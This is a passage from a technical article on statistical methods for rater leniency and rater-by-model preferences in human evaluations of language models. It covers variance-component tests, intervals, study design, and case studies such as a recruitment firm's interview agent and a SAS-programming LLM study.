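Most analysts use the likelihood-ratio test. They fit the model with and without the rater intercept and double the difference between the two log-likelihoods. For most parameters, this statistic follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom when the extra term is unnecessary, and the 5% critical value is 3.84. A variance is different because it can't be negative. Verbeke and Molenberghs explain that when the true variance is zero, a slightly negative variance would fit best in half of large samples. The estimate is then set to zero, so the two models fit equally well and the statistic is exactly zero. In the other half, a slightly positive variance fits best and the statistic follows the usual chi-square distribution.

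The statistic therefore follows a 50:50 mixture of zeros and the usual chi-square distribution. The cutoff for a 5% false-positive rate is 2.71, the value that a chi-square variable exceeds 10% of the time. For any statistic above zero, the correct large-sample p-value is half the usual one.

Common programs handle this differently. The `ranova` function in lmerTest, an R package that adds tests to lme4, uses the ordinary chi-square distribution. In the Geneva memo's example, with 300 observations from 100 people, it gives a p-value of 0.011, where the mixture gives 0.0055. According to SAS's *One- and Two-Sided Testing, Mixture Distributions*, the GLIMMIX procedure in SAS uses the mixture by default and marks the result "MI", unless the user asks for the classical version. It does not compute the mixture when another variance in the model, such as the one for tasks, is estimated at zero.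 Two teams analysing the same scores can therefore report p-values that differ by a factor of two, so a paper should name the reference distribution as well as the test.

For raters A, B and C, the tests give these p-values:

| Test | p-value |
|---|---:|
| Wald, one-sided | 0.19 |
| Likelihood ratio, ordinary chi-square | 0.036 |
| Likelihood ratio, 50:50 mixture | 0.018 |
| Exact F | 0.016 |

### Why the 50:50 mixture fails with few raters

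The mixture agrees well with the exact test in this example, but it isn't reliable for small panels. The review *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings* (2022) notes that the standard derivation, by Stram and Lee, assumes that the data split into many independent blocks. Crossed ratings don't split this way, because the raters score the same outputs, and there are few raters. With three equally lenient raters and 30 outputs, the test statistic is zero in 63% of samples, rather than the 50% implied by the mixture, and its positive values don't follow the usual chi-square distribution.

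For that design, the exact F test implies that the correct 5% critical value for the restricted likelihood ratio is 1.87. An analyst who uses 2.71 will wrongly reject equal leniency only 2.8% of the time, and one who uses 3.84 only 1.3% of the time. These larger critical values also make the test more likely to miss real differences in leniency, and an evaluation team often hopes to find no differences.

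The 2022 review describes a solution that Ciprian Crainiceanu and David Ruppert published in 2004. They showed that the statistic's exact distribution for a finite sample depends on eigenvalues that an analyst can compute from the design (who scored what). The analyst then simulates thousands of values from that distribution, and the p-value is the share at least as large as the observed value. Their result covers models with one variance besides the residual variance. A crossed evaluation has at least two, for outputs and raters, but treating the outputs as fixed effects leaves one.

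For more complicated models, analysts can use a parametric bootstrap. They fit the model without the rater intercept, simulate many sets of scores from it, fit the models with and without the intercept to each set, and count how often the simulated statistic is at least as large as the real one. This is slower but allows for missing scores and several random effects. *Bootstrap test procedure for variance components in nonlinear mixed effects models* (2023) proposes a version designed to work when some of the untested variances are also zero.

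### Showing that the variance is small

None of these tests can show that raters are alike. A non-significant result means the data are compatible with zero rater variance, but data from only three raters are usually compatible with a large variance too. To conclude that the rater variance is small, a team needs an upper confidence limit below a margin it chose before seeing the scores.

The margin should depend on how large a difference the team can tolerate. For example, a rater standard deviation of 0.25 points would make the averages of two separate panels of three raters differ by about 0.2 points. A team that considers this harmless could set its margin at 0.25.

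In a balanced crossed design with n outputs, the one-sided 95% upper limit comes from the same F distribution as the exact test:

**upper limit for rater variance / residual variance = (observed ratio of mean squares / 5% point of F − 1) / n**

Suppose three raters score 30 outputs, and the rater mean square is half the residual mean square. The estimated rater variance is then zero, and no test will find a difference between the raters. The lower 5% point of F with 2 and 58 degrees of freedom is 0.0513, so the upper limit on the ratio of rater variance to residual variance is (0.5/0.0513 − 1)/30 = 0.29. If the residual variance is 1, the rater standard deviation could be as high as 0.54 points, more than twice the margin.

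A team can calculate its chance of success in advance. The next table assumes a residual variance of 1 and raters who really are much alike, with a standard deviation of only 0.1. It gives the chance that the upper limit will be below 0.25:

| Raters | 30 outputs | 300 outputs |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 11% | 22% |
| 9 | 35% | 90% |
| 16 | 61% | over 99% |

Three raters would have only a 27% chance of revealing the rater variance, even if they scored an unlimited number of outputs. Scoring more outputs is worthwhile with nine raters, because noise is then the main obstacle.

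### How intervals differ

Software offers several ways of computing an interval, and with few raters they disagree most about the upper limit. Suppose three raters' averages over a very large number of outputs are 4.0, 3.5 and 3.0, a standard deviation of 0.5. Nominal 95% intervals for the rater standard deviation are then:

| Method | Interval | How often the true value is above the upper limit |
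|---|---:|---:|
| Exact, from the chi-square distribution | 0.26 to 3.1 | 2.5% |
| Profile, restricted likelihood | 0.24 to 2.1 | 5.5% |
| Profile, ordinary likelihood | 0.22 to 1.2 | 16% |
| Bootstrap, resampling the three raters | 0 to 0.58 | more than half the time |

A profile interval contains the values that a likelihood-ratio test would not reject, usually with a cut-off of 3.84. With three raters, the choice between restricted and ordinary likelihood matters a great deal. Shedden and Ekvall (2026) point out in *Score-based confidence intervals for variance-covariance parameters in linear mixed models* that lme4 always computes profile intervals from the ordinary likelihood, even when the user fits the model with REML. An lme4 user could therefore report a variance estimate from one likelihood and an upper limit from the other that is much too low.

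The bootstrap that resamples raters does worst because it can only reuse the three raters in the sample. One resample in nine contains the same rater three times, so it has no variation between raters, and no resample can contain anyone more lenient than the most lenient of the three. Separately, Shedden and Ekvall note that when the true variance is zero, bootstrapping can remain inaccurate even in large samples.

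They also simulated larger designs. For the covariance between an intercept and a slope in 20 groups, nominal 95% Wald intervals contained the true value between 90% and 99.5% of the time, depending on how close the variances were to zero and the correlation to one. In models with up to seven variance parameters, chosen as especially hard cases, the coverage of likelihood-ratio intervals fell as low as 65%. Coverage depends on the unknown true values, so an analyst can't simply adjust the intervals to correct it.

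Their alternative uses the score, the slope of the log-likelihood at a proposed value of the variance. When the true variance is near zero, the best estimate is often exactly zero, which distorts the Wald and likelihood-ratio statistics. The score avoids this problem because it can point towards negative values even though the variance can't be negative. In the simulation with 20 groups, score-based intervals had coverage of 94.5% to 95.6%. In a study of 158 children with autism, the method gave finite intervals for all four variance parameters, while three of lme4's four intervals had an endpoint at zero or infinity because the calculation had failed.

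Score-based intervals are a good choice for panels of twenty or more, but their coverage is guaranteed only as the sample grows. The closest result for small crossed designs is Ekvall and Bottai's bound on the error of the normal approximation behind these intervals. With restricted likelihood, this bound applies only with at least 11 raters. *Fast and reliable confidence intervals for a variance component* (Zhang, Ekvall and Molstad, 2024) reports coverage near 95% in small samples too, but for models with a single variance component.

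*Universal inference for variance components* (2025), a later paper by the same three statisticians, gives intervals that are valid for any sample size, even when other variances are zero, but the intervals are wide. In data on white blood cells in mice, Shedden and Ekvall found them 1.7 to 3.1 times as wide as their own for four of five variances, and unbounded for the fifth. For a simple balanced evaluation with a handful of raters, the F-based limit is easier to compute and needs no large-sample approximation.

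### Priors and estimates that avoid zero

A Bayesian analysis combines the likelihood with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of the variance was before anyone saw the scores. With few raters, the choice of prior can matter more than the data. Gelman (2006) shows this in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, using estimates of how much coaching programmes in eight schools raised test scores. A uniform prior, which treats all standard deviations as equally plausible, worked well with all eight schools, but when only the first three were analysed, the results gave substantial probability to unrealistically large differences between schools.

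The same happens with raters. If three raters average 4.0, 3.5 and 3.0, a uniform prior on the standard deviation between raters gives a 95% interval of 0.32 to 23 points, on a scale four points wide. With fewer than three raters, this prior doesn't produce a valid posterior distribution.

For small numbers of groups, Gelman recommends a weakly informative prior, which makes unrealistic values unlikely without representing everything the analyst knows. In the example with three schools, he used a half-Cauchy prior with a scale of 25 points, since the true standard deviation was probably well below 100. He advises against the inverse-gamma priors that were then common, because the results depend heavily on an arbitrary setting when the variance is close to zero. Gelman later came to prefer a half-normal prior, which makes large values even less likely (*How about zero-excluding priors for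 hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation*, a 2018 post on his blog).

A half-normal prior with a scale of 1 point brings the interval for the three raters down to 0.28 to 1.75. With the same scores, reducing the scale to 0.25 lowers the upper limit to 0.67. An analyst who then concludes that raters differ by less than 0.7 points is relying mostly on the prior. That can be reasonable if the prior comes from earlier panels of similar raters, but readers should see how the result changes with a wider prior.

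Other methods are meant to give a better single estimate. Chung, Rabe-Hesketh and colleagues (2013), in *A Nondegenerate Penalized Likelihood Estimator for Variance Parameters in Multilevel Models*, observe that zero estimates are common with few groups even when a true variance of zero is implausible. They add a penalty that rules out zero, which by default amounts to adding the logarithm of the standard deviation to the log-likelihood. When the ordinary estimate is zero, the penalized estimate is about one standard error above it, so it remains consistent with the data.

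For the three raters above, whose rater mean square is half the residual mean square, adding this penalty to the restricted likelihood raises the estimated rater standard deviation from 0 to 0.23 when the residual variance is held at 1. The new estimate is a better basis for planning the next study because it doesn't assume that new raters will all be equally lenient. But it isn't evidence that these raters differ, since the method gives a positive estimate whatever the scores are.

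Gelman also distinguishes the standard deviation in the population from the standard deviation among the observed groups; papers often confuse the two. If three raters have scored hundreds of outputs, their scores can give a precise estimate of the standard deviation among those three, but not of the standard deviation in the population of raters.

### Whether to drop a rater term estimated at zero

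When lme4 warns of a singular fit, many analysts remove the rater intercept. If its estimated variance is exactly zero, removing it changes none of the other estimates or standard errors, because all raters were already equally lenient in the fitted model. The University of Geneva memo says that leaving a singular term in the model probably makes a negligible difference to the fixed effects.

Either model may give standard errors that are too small. In the earlier design of three raters and 30 outputs, with residual and output variances of 1 and a rater standard deviation of 0.32, the overall average has a true standard error of 0.28. If the rater variance is estimated at zero, the estimated standard error is about 0.21, whether or not the analyst keeps the rater term. The confidence interval for the average score across clinicians in general would then be a quarter too narrow.

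Dropping the term whenever a test isn't significant is worse, because it discards positive estimates too. In 53% of studies with three raters and a standard deviation of 0.32, the exact test would lead an analyst to drop a term that belongs in the model. The Geneva memo advises against testing random intercepts unless the research question concerns them. For those who do test them, it reports a textbook's suggestion to use a 10% significance level.

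Comparing models by AIC, a measure that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, can mislead when the models are fitted with different kinds of likelihood. In the memo's example, when both models used ordinary likelihood, the model with the intercept had a lower AIC (938.4) than the model without it (942.6). Fitting the model with the intercept by restricted likelihood instead gave an AIC of 945.2, which made leaving the intercept out seem better.

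A sensible default is to keep the rater intercept whenever raters scored more than one output each, because that design makes their scores dependent. Analysts can then report the estimate of zero with its upper limit, and repeat the main analysis with the rater standard deviation fixed at a plausible positive value, such as 0.3 or 0.5. If the conclusion still holds, the estimate of zero hardly matters.

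### Spending a budget on outputs or raters

A team with a fixed number of ratings has to choose between many outputs with few raters each and fewer outputs with many raters each. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulated this choice for comparisons of two models against human judgments. Even with 1,000 outputs, a significant difference in mean absolute error (the average gap between a model's scores and the human ones) required at least 25 raters per output. But the simulations treated every rating as independent, as though a different person had supplied each one.

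Pandita and colleagues removed that assumption in May 2026 with a multi-level bootstrap. Their main dataset contains 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by the same 123 people. They created each new dataset by drawing conversations at random with replacement, then drawing raters the same way and keeping each rater's scores together. For comparison, they drew raters separately for each conversation, which breaks the link between one person's scores. They then simulated a model that matched the human ratings and another with 30% of its responses randomly altered, and checked how many ratings it took to tell the two apart.

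With 1,000 ratings and mean absolute error as the measure, the best division was 25 conversations with 40 raters each when the analysis ignored the link between a person's ratings in different conversations, and the p-value was 0.020. With the link included, the best division was 10 conversations with 100 raters each, and the p-value rose to 0.032. Accounting for the habits people carry between conversations thus made raters more valuable relative to conversations, as the theory of rater variance would predict.

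The effect was larger in a set of 107,620 social media comments, which raters had scored in batches of 20. When the bootstrap kept each batch's raters together, the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. In the chatbot data, when only 20% of the weaker model's responses were altered, accuracy couldn't distinguish the two models even with 50,000 ratings.

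In the comment data, a single rater per comment was the best use of the budget for measuring accuracy, which here compares each model with the most common human answer. Measures that compare whole distributions of answers benefited more from additional raters. The results come from comparing two simulated models, so they don't give a minimum panel size for estimating the rater variance itself. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that drawing repeatedly from a limited pool is an imperfect substitute for recruiting more people. Enlarging the pool should come first, because drawing repeatedly from the same five people doesn't add new raters.

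Many published datasets can't support either kind of analysis. Pandita and colleagues found few with both enough ratings per output and persistent rater identifiers, the labels that show which scores came from the same person. Public benchmarks often have only three to five ratings per output and omit these identifiers. Without them, leniency becomes part of the residual variance, and the rater variance can't be estimated no matter how many raters there are. Publishing an anonymous code for each rater would supply the identifiers with almost no effort.

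## Whether differences in leniency change the comparison between models

A team that only wants to know which of two models is better may not need to estimate the rater variance. If every rater scores both models equally often, a lenient rater raises both averages by the same amount, so the gap between them stays the same. Leniency distorts the comparison when lenient raters score more of one model's outputs than the other's, or when a rater is more lenient towards one model.

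### Why rater intercepts cancel

Suppose three raters each score 50 outputs from model A and 50 from model B, and their intercepts are u₁, u₂ and u₃. Averaging the basic equation over A's 150 scores gives

**A's average = mean + effect of A + (u₁ + u₂ + u₃)/3 + noise**

where the noise combines A's output effects and residuals. B's average contains the same (u₁ + u₂ + u₃)/3, so subtracting one average from the other removes it:

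**A's average − B's average = effect of A − effect of B + difference in noise**

If each rater gives the same share of every model's scores, rater leniency cancels out of the gap between models, however large the rater intercepts are. The rater variance also drops out of the gap's standard error. In the Hong Kong infection-control study, evaluators accounted for up to 48% of the variance in scores, but all sixteen scored every output, so their general leniency couldn't favour any of the three models. Gemini produced fewer outputs than the others, but each evaluator still gave a sixteenth of every model's scores.

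Leniency cancels out exactly only if it adds the same number of points to every score, which it can't do near the top of a scale. In the earlier Rasch example, the outstanding output leads the ordinary one by 0.82 points with the average rater and by 1.44 with the harsh rater. Both raters prefer the same output, so severity of this kind usually changes the size of a model's lead, not the models' order.

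### When raters score unequal shares

If rater r gives a share a of A's scores and a share b of B's, that rater's intercept enters A's average multiplied by a and B's average multiplied by b. The gap between the models then contains a bias:

**bias = sum over raters of (a − b) × rater intercept**

Take two raters with intercepts of 0.3 and −0.3, so that they are 0.6 points apart. The lenient one gives 70% of A's scores and 30% of B's, and the harsh one gives the rest. The bias is

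**(0.7 − 0.3) × 0.3 + (0.3 − 0.7) × (−0.3) = 0.24**

Model A looks 0.24 points better even if the two models are equally good. Collecting more scores in the same proportions makes this false gap more convincing. If scores from one rater for one model have a variance of 1, the standard error of the gap is about 0.20 with 50 scores per model and 0.045 with 1,000. The bias stays at 0.24, which is about one standard error in the first case and more than five in the second.

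A team can predict the likely size of the bias before scoring starts. If the intercepts are independent draws, the variance of the bias is the rater variance multiplied by the sum of the squared differences in shares. For the 70/30 split, that sum is 0.32, so with the rater variance of 0.222 from the worked example of raters A, B and C, the bias has a standard deviation of 0.27 points. For Ana and Ben, who each scored only one model, the sum is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.67 points, as calculated earlier. With equal shares, the sum is zero and so is the bias.

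If software sends each output to one randomly chosen rater, the shares differ only by chance and the bias averages zero over repeated studies. With the same rater variance, the bias's standard deviation would be at most 0.09 points with 50 outputs per model and 0.03 with 500.

Fixed rater effects can also remove the bias after scoring if some raters scored both models. In the 70/30 case, the standard error is only 9% larger than it would be with equal shares, but with a 95/5 split it is 2.3 times as large.

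### When a rater favours one model

Neither equal shares nor a correction for severity removes a rater-by-model interaction. If a rater likes model A's style and gives it half a point extra, that half point stays in the rater's gap between A and B. Here is a crossed design in which three raters disagree about the models but have the same overall average:

| Rater | Average for A | Average for B | Overall average | A's lead |
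|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 3.7 | −1.0 |

A statistical model with only a rater intercept captures differences between raters' overall averages. Here those averages are equal, so the rater mean square is zero and the estimated rater variance is exactly zero. The raters' disagreement about the two LLMs ends up in the residual variance, where it looks like noise. The LLMs tie with this panel, but replacing rater 3 with another person like rater 1 would put A ahead by 0.67 points.

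A milder version appears in the human evaluation for *PsychAgent* (2026), a paper about a counselling chatbot. Two graduate students with training in psychology scored 522 dialogues by PsychAgent and two rival systems on four criteria, using a five-point scale. The paper lists how far a language model's scores differed from each student's, and subtracting those figures gives the difference between the students:

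| Dialogues scored | Student B minus student A |
|---|---:|
| All | +0.02 |
| PsychAgent | +0.08 |
| Qwen3-Max | +0.08 |
| TheraMind | −0.09 |

Overall the students were almost equally lenient, but PsychAgent's lead over TheraMind was 0.17 points larger in student B's scores than in student A's. The students gave identical scores 74% of the time and were nearly always within a point of each other. This implies a standard error of roughly 0.03 to 0.05 for the 0.17-point difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. It was still too small to change the ranking of the three systems, which was the same for both students.

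Automated raters can have the same problem. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), a language model scored teaching assistants' feedback lower than human raters did, and scored a language model's feedback higher. Averaging the two differences would make this rater look more neutral than it was. Analysts who use Rasch models call such patterns differential rater functioning. Sachdeva and Boudol describe how to look for them by adding a term for each combination of rater and question. A positive term means that the rater is harsher on that question than the rater's general severity predicts.

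Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, estimated how much raters differ in their preference for one model over another. They fitted mixed-effects models to six sets of human ratings of generated text, with between 15 and 176 raters each, and used the results to build a low-variance and a high-variance scenario. On a scale from 0 to 1, these preferences had a standard deviation of 0.04 in the low-variance scenario and 0.11 in the high-variance one, equivalent to 0.16 and 0.44 points on a five-point scale. General leniency had a standard deviation of only 0.01 in both scenarios.

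They then simulated crossed evaluations. In the high-variance scenario, an evaluation with three raters and 100 outputs had less than an 80% chance of detecting a difference between models smaller than about 0.2, which is 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Three was the most common number of ratings per output in the 2019 conference papers they surveyed.

### Estimating raters' preferences

To estimate these preferences, an analyst gives each rater a random slope as well as an intercept. With two models, the slope is the amount by which a rater's gap between A and B differs from the average rater's gap. In lme4 notation:

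```
score ~ model + (1 | task) + (1 | output) + (model | rater)
```

With ten models, this formula has 55 variances and covariances for the raters alone, far too many for a small panel. A simpler version uses a single variance for all combinations of rater and model:

```
score ~ model + (1 | task) + (1 | output) + (1 | rater) + (1 | rater:model)
```

For two models, the slope variance is twice the `rater:model` variance. Averaging over raters divides it by their number, as it does the rater variance, and *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) applies the same rule to automated scoring. If R raters all score the same n outputs per model, then

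**variance of the gap = slope variance/R + 2 × output variance/n + 2 × residual variance/(n × R)**

More outputs shrink the last two terms but not the first. The following table assumes a slope standard deviation of 0.4 points, close to the high-variance scenario, and output and residual variances of 0.5:

| Raters | Outputs per model | Standard error of the gap | Standard error if the analyst ignores slopes |
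|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 50 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 500 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| 12 | 50 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 12 | 500 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

With three raters and 50 outputs per model, an analyst who ignores the slopes would find a significant difference between two equally good models in about 26% of studies, instead of 5%. With 500 outputs per model, this rises to about 67%. The three raters in such a study do prefer one model on average, but raters in general do not.

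Estimating the slopes requires each rater to score several outputs from each model. Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, points out that with only one score per rater and condition, slope variance can't be distinguished from noise. The analysis doesn't need a slope in that case, because the residual variance already includes the slope variance.

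Barr also simulated the effect of leaving out a needed slope. The simulated analyses tested whether two groups of people responded differently to a condition, as when a team asks whether doctors and nurses prefer different LLMs. Each dataset had 24 people, and there was no real difference between the groups. Intercept-only models still showed a significant difference in 17% of datasets with 4 scores per person in each condition, and in 40% of datasets with 16. Including the slope reduced the rate to about 6%.

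In *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised language models, each participant rated four models in four domains. The main statistical model has only an intercept for each participant, which accounts for overall leniency but not for preferences for particular language models. If those preferences had half the variance of the residual, the correct standard errors for comparisons between language models would be about 1.5 times those from the intercept-only model. Recruiting more participants would shrink both sets of standard errors without changing that ratio.

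The argument against always fitting slopes is that they reduce statistical power when raters have no such preferences. *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* (2015) shows this loss in simulations where the true slope variance is zero, and favours using the data to choose which terms to keep. In Barr's simulations, where slopes did vary, the loss was modest once power had been adjusted for false positives (0.47 with the slope and 0.50 without it, at 4 scores per condition). Using the data to choose is also risky with a small panel. With three raters, 50 outputs per model and a slope standard deviation of 0.2, a test for the interaction would miss it in 64% of studies. If the comparison is meant to hold for other raters, it is safer to keep the slope, or at least to publish each rater's gap between the models.

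Adding slopes for the models changes the meaning of the rater intercept. With lme4's default coding, the rater intercept variance reported for `(model | rater)` describes leniency towards the first model only, so reordering the models changes it. Card and colleagues estimated a standard deviation of zero for the rater intercept in three of their six datasets, but they also gave each rater a separate slope for every model. High slopes for all the models could therefore capture a rater's general leniency and leave nothing for the intercept, so those zeros are weak evidence that the raters were equally lenient.

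### A change of reviewers at a recruitment firm

Zhang and Esposito found the bias from unequal shares in a company's records. They compared one AI agent with itself over time, so batches of recordings take the place of models in the formula. The agent, Zara, conducts live job interviews by voice and video for the recruitment firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, three reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches, using a checklist whose items fall into nine families, such as latency, speech pacing and conversation structure. Zhang and Esposito averaged the nine family scores into an index and expressed it in standard deviations.

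Reviewer A scored recordings in every batch and worked alone until 21 May. Reviewer B then joined and scored roughly half of each batch. Reviewer C scored only 47 recordings, all in one batch. In the batches they shared, B's index scores were 0.79 standard deviations below A's. Batch alone explained 1.4% of the variance in the index, and batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%.

B's arrival made the agent look as if it had stopped improving. B scored none of the 9 May batch and 112 of the 260 recordings (43%) in the 10 August batch. The bias in the comparison between those batches is therefore 0.43 × −0.79 = −0.34. The index rose by 0.48 between the two dates after adjustment for reviewers, but the raw average rose by only 0.13. Over the whole period, the raw trend was 0.002 standard deviations a month, indistinguishable from zero, and the adjusted trend was 0.102 (standard error 0.021).

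The same change of reviewers had the opposite effect on critical failures, such as a lost connection or sound badly out of sync with the picture. Within the same batches, B's rate of flagging these was 2.2 percentage points lower than A's. The raw rate's fall of 1.16 points a month was statistically significant, but the adjusted rate's fall of 0.78 points was not. B was harsher than A on the checklist but more lenient on critical failures, so no single severity figure could correct both.

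B's severity also varied from item to item on the checklist. B scored 1.40 standard deviations below A on latency but only 0.13 below on conversation structure, and the two agreed on freezes, interruptions and whether sound matched picture. Zhang and Esposito observe that the reviewers agreed on items that recorded an event but differed on those that required a judgment of degree, such as how long a pause is too long. A firm that applied one average correction to every item could still misjudge which part of its agent most needed repair.

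The adjustment assumes that the gap between A and B stayed constant. Zhang and Esposito tested this by estimating the gap separately in each of the nine batches that both reviewers scored. B was harsher in all nine, by between 0.53 and 0.90 standard deviations, but the gap varied more between batches than chance would readily explain (Q = 19.0 with 8 degrees of freedom, p = 0.015). A standard meta-analytic calculation from their figures suggests that the true gap varied with a standard deviation of about 0.11. Because B scored about half of each batch, this would shift a batch's adjusted score by about 0.05, which is small beside the estimated rise of 0.53 from March to August. They also estimated the trend from A's scores alone, which need no adjustment, and found it to be 0.124 a month.

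A and B scored different recordings from the same batches, which is a weaker point in the design. If B tended to get the harder interviews, B would look more severe than B really was. The check using only A's scores wouldn't reveal this, because A's share would have become easier when B arrived. This explanation is unlikely, though, because harder interviews should also have given B more freezes and critical failures to report. Instead, the two reviewers agreed on freezes, and B reported fewer critical failures.

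Adjusting for reviewers also can't show that the agent improved, because the people it interviewed changed. Software and engineering roles rose from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May. Referrals supplied 79% of applicants for jobs posted in April and 44% for those posted in August. The recordings have no labels for job or candidate, so Zhang and Esposito couldn't adjust for either change. They point out that scores improved mainly in areas the engineers had worked on, and that support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues. Both facts support a real improvement, although a new mix of candidates could also complain at a different rate. Scores could also have risen without the agent improving if A and B had both become more generous over the summer.

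### Assigning outputs to raters

Teams can avoid most of these problems when they decide who scores what. The table shows what each kind of assignment does to three rater effects in a comparison between models:

| Assignment | General leniency | Reaction to a particular task | Preference for a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rater scores every output | cancels | cancels | remains |
| One rater scores all models' outputs for a task | cancels | cancels | remains |
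| Each rater scores equal numbers from each model, at random | cancels | adds noise | remains |
| Each output goes to a random rater | adds noise | adds noise | remains |
| Raters choose, or whoever is free scores the next output | can bias the result | can bias the result | remains |

Having every rater score every output gives the most information, including how far apart each rater places the models, but it multiplies the cost by the number of raters. Assigning all the outputs for a task to the same rater keeps most of the benefit for much less money. If that rater dislikes legal questions, for example, the scores of all the models' answers to a legal question drop equally.

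Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, compared such assignments using nearly 140,000 ratings of machine translations. Professional translators had rated 15 English-to-German and 13 English-to-Chinese systems, with three raters for every document. Riley and colleagues simulated many smaller studies by repeatedly drawing subsets of these ratings, then measured how often a second study preserved the direction of every significant difference found in the first.

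When one rater scored all the systems' translations of a document, rankings were about twice as stable in the German data as when translations were assigned to raters without regard to system. Giving each rater the same number of translations from each system, but from different documents, also made rankings much more stable, though the gain was generally smaller. The simulated studies all drew on the same seven raters for German and six for Chinese, so the results don't show that a new panel would have ranked the systems the same way.

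Standardising each rater's scores helped most in the poorly designed studies. For Chinese, it could make up for assigning outputs to raters without considering which system produced them. But a rater's standardised scores depend on what else that rater scored. *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021) used simulations based on a translation competition's data to show that one unusually good or bad system can change the ranking of the others. Comparing raw and standardised rankings is still an easy way to check a finished evaluation. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) found that the two rankings mostly agreed when raters saw only text, and interpreted this as a sign that the systems were spread evenly across raters.

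Riley and colleagues also found that, for a fixed number of ratings, one rating per output gave more stable rankings than two ratings each for half as many documents. Card and colleagues recommend more raters per output, but in their simulations every rater scores every output, so adding raters per output means a larger panel, which averages out individual preferences for particular models. Riley and colleagues kept the panel the same, so the two results are compatible. A team can follow both recommendations by recruiting many raters and giving each one all the models' outputs for a different set of tasks.

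The raters should also do similar amounts of work. If one of three raters does 80% of the scoring and the others do 10% each, their preferences for particular models add about twice as much variance to the comparison as they would with equal workloads. Riley and colleagues also recommend equal workloads, although only their German results supported this. In their Chinese data, studies in which a few raters did most of the scoring were more stable.

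The same principles apply to comparisons between scoring methods. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) tested three methods by having the same three annotators score each translation under all of them, so a difference between methods couldn't come from using different annotators.

When a panel has to change during an evaluation, the old and new raters should overlap. Zhang and Esposito recommend having at least one person score in every batch, sending part of each batch to two raters, and estimating severity within batches before reporting any trend. Having both raters score the same outputs is better than giving them different halves of a batch. With the residual variance of 0.5 used earlier, 50 shared outputs would give a standard error of 0.14 points for the difference between an old and a new rater. If the new rater replaced the old one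 for half the scoring, correcting for this difference would add a standard error of about 0.07 points to the comparison between earlier and later batches.

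## Whether a near-zero rater variance shows that an evaluation was fair

Raters may score alike because they all judged well, because they all made the same mistake, or because the scoring procedure left them little to disagree about. A near-zero rater variance in a finished evaluation therefore doesn't by itself show that the evaluation was fair, though some teams present it as evidence of fairness. They reason that if raters hardly differ in leniency, the scores didn't depend on who gave them.

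### The SAS programming study

A clear example is *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Statistical Programming* (Song, Xie and colleagues, February 2025), which tested whether LLMs can write programs in SAS, a commercial language for statistical analysis. The study used 65 datasets and 207 tasks at undergraduate to master's level, such as comparing group means or fitting a survival model, each with a correct program checked by hand. GPT 3.5, GPT 4.0 and Llama 3.1 70B each attempted every task, producing 621 outputs. Newer models have long since replaced all three, but the study's method is still useful.

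Nine people with experience of SAS did the scoring after a training session. They worked in three groups of three, and each group had its own criteria and material:

| Group | What the raters read | Criteria | Mean score (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---:|
| 1 | the program, beside the hand-checked one | five, on correctness, readability and conciseness | 23.5 out of 25 (1.3) |
| 2 | the log that SAS writes while running the program | two, on errors and warnings | 6.1 out of 10 (4.4) |
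| 3 | the log and the printed results | three, on correctness, relevance and redundancy | 7.8 out of 15 (6.3) |

Three raters scored each of the 621 outputs on each of ten criteria, for a total of 18,630 scores. Each criterion had a scale from 1 to 5, with zero for programs that produced nothing to score. The raters didn't know which model had written a program, and they saw the three models' answers to each task in random order.

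Song and colleagues then looked for differences in leniency, to "account for potential biases and ensure a fair evaluation process". In lme4 notation, their model was:

```
score ~ model + criterion + (1 | rater)
```

The estimated rater variance was 0.0014 (a standard deviation of 0.04 points) and the residual variance was 2.8027. Song and colleagues compared the two and concluded that the raters had shown "a high level of consistency".

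### What the 0.0014 measures

No rater scored criteria from more than one group. If all three readers of the printed results had been a point harsher than the readers of the code, the model would have lowered its estimates for their three criteria by a point and left the rater intercepts unchanged. The rater variance therefore reflects only differences within each trio. Each trio provides two independent differences, so the study has six degrees of freedom for estimating the rater variance, despite its 18,630 scores.

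Rules decided many of those scores in advance. A program that ran without errors or warnings received full marks on both of group 2's criteria. If an error prevented any output, the program got zero on those two criteria and on all three of group 3's. Raters could not be lenient or harsh in these cases, and the spread of the scores suggests that such cases were common. The standard deviation of group 2's scores was 4.4, close to the 4.9 it would have been if every program had received either 0 or 10 points, with the same mean of 6.1.

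The overall rater variance can be near zero even when raters differ noticeably in leniency on the outputs that require judgment, because scores fixed by rules dilute those differences. Suppose rules fix 80% of the scores, and the raters' leniency has a standard deviation of 0.25 points on the remaining 20%. The standard deviation of their average leniency across all scores is then only 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 points.

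Before the analysis, a central system also flagged anomalies in the scores, and a quality controller for each group resolved inconsistencies. If a controller brought a harsh score into line with the others, its harshness no longer contributed to the rater variance. The effect may have been slight, but nobody can measure it from the final scores. *StatLLM* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset that contains only group and total scores for each output, so outsiders can't re-estimate the rater variance either.

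The comparison with 2.80 is the most misleading part of the argument. The statistical model has no output effect, so the difference between a perfect program and one that crashed counts as residual variance, together with any inconsistency in the scoring. The group scores show how large the first part is. Dividing each group's standard deviation by its number of criteria gives the spread of the outputs' average scores per criterion, which is 0.26, 2.21 and 2.10 points. Squaring these figures and weighting them by the number of criteria gives

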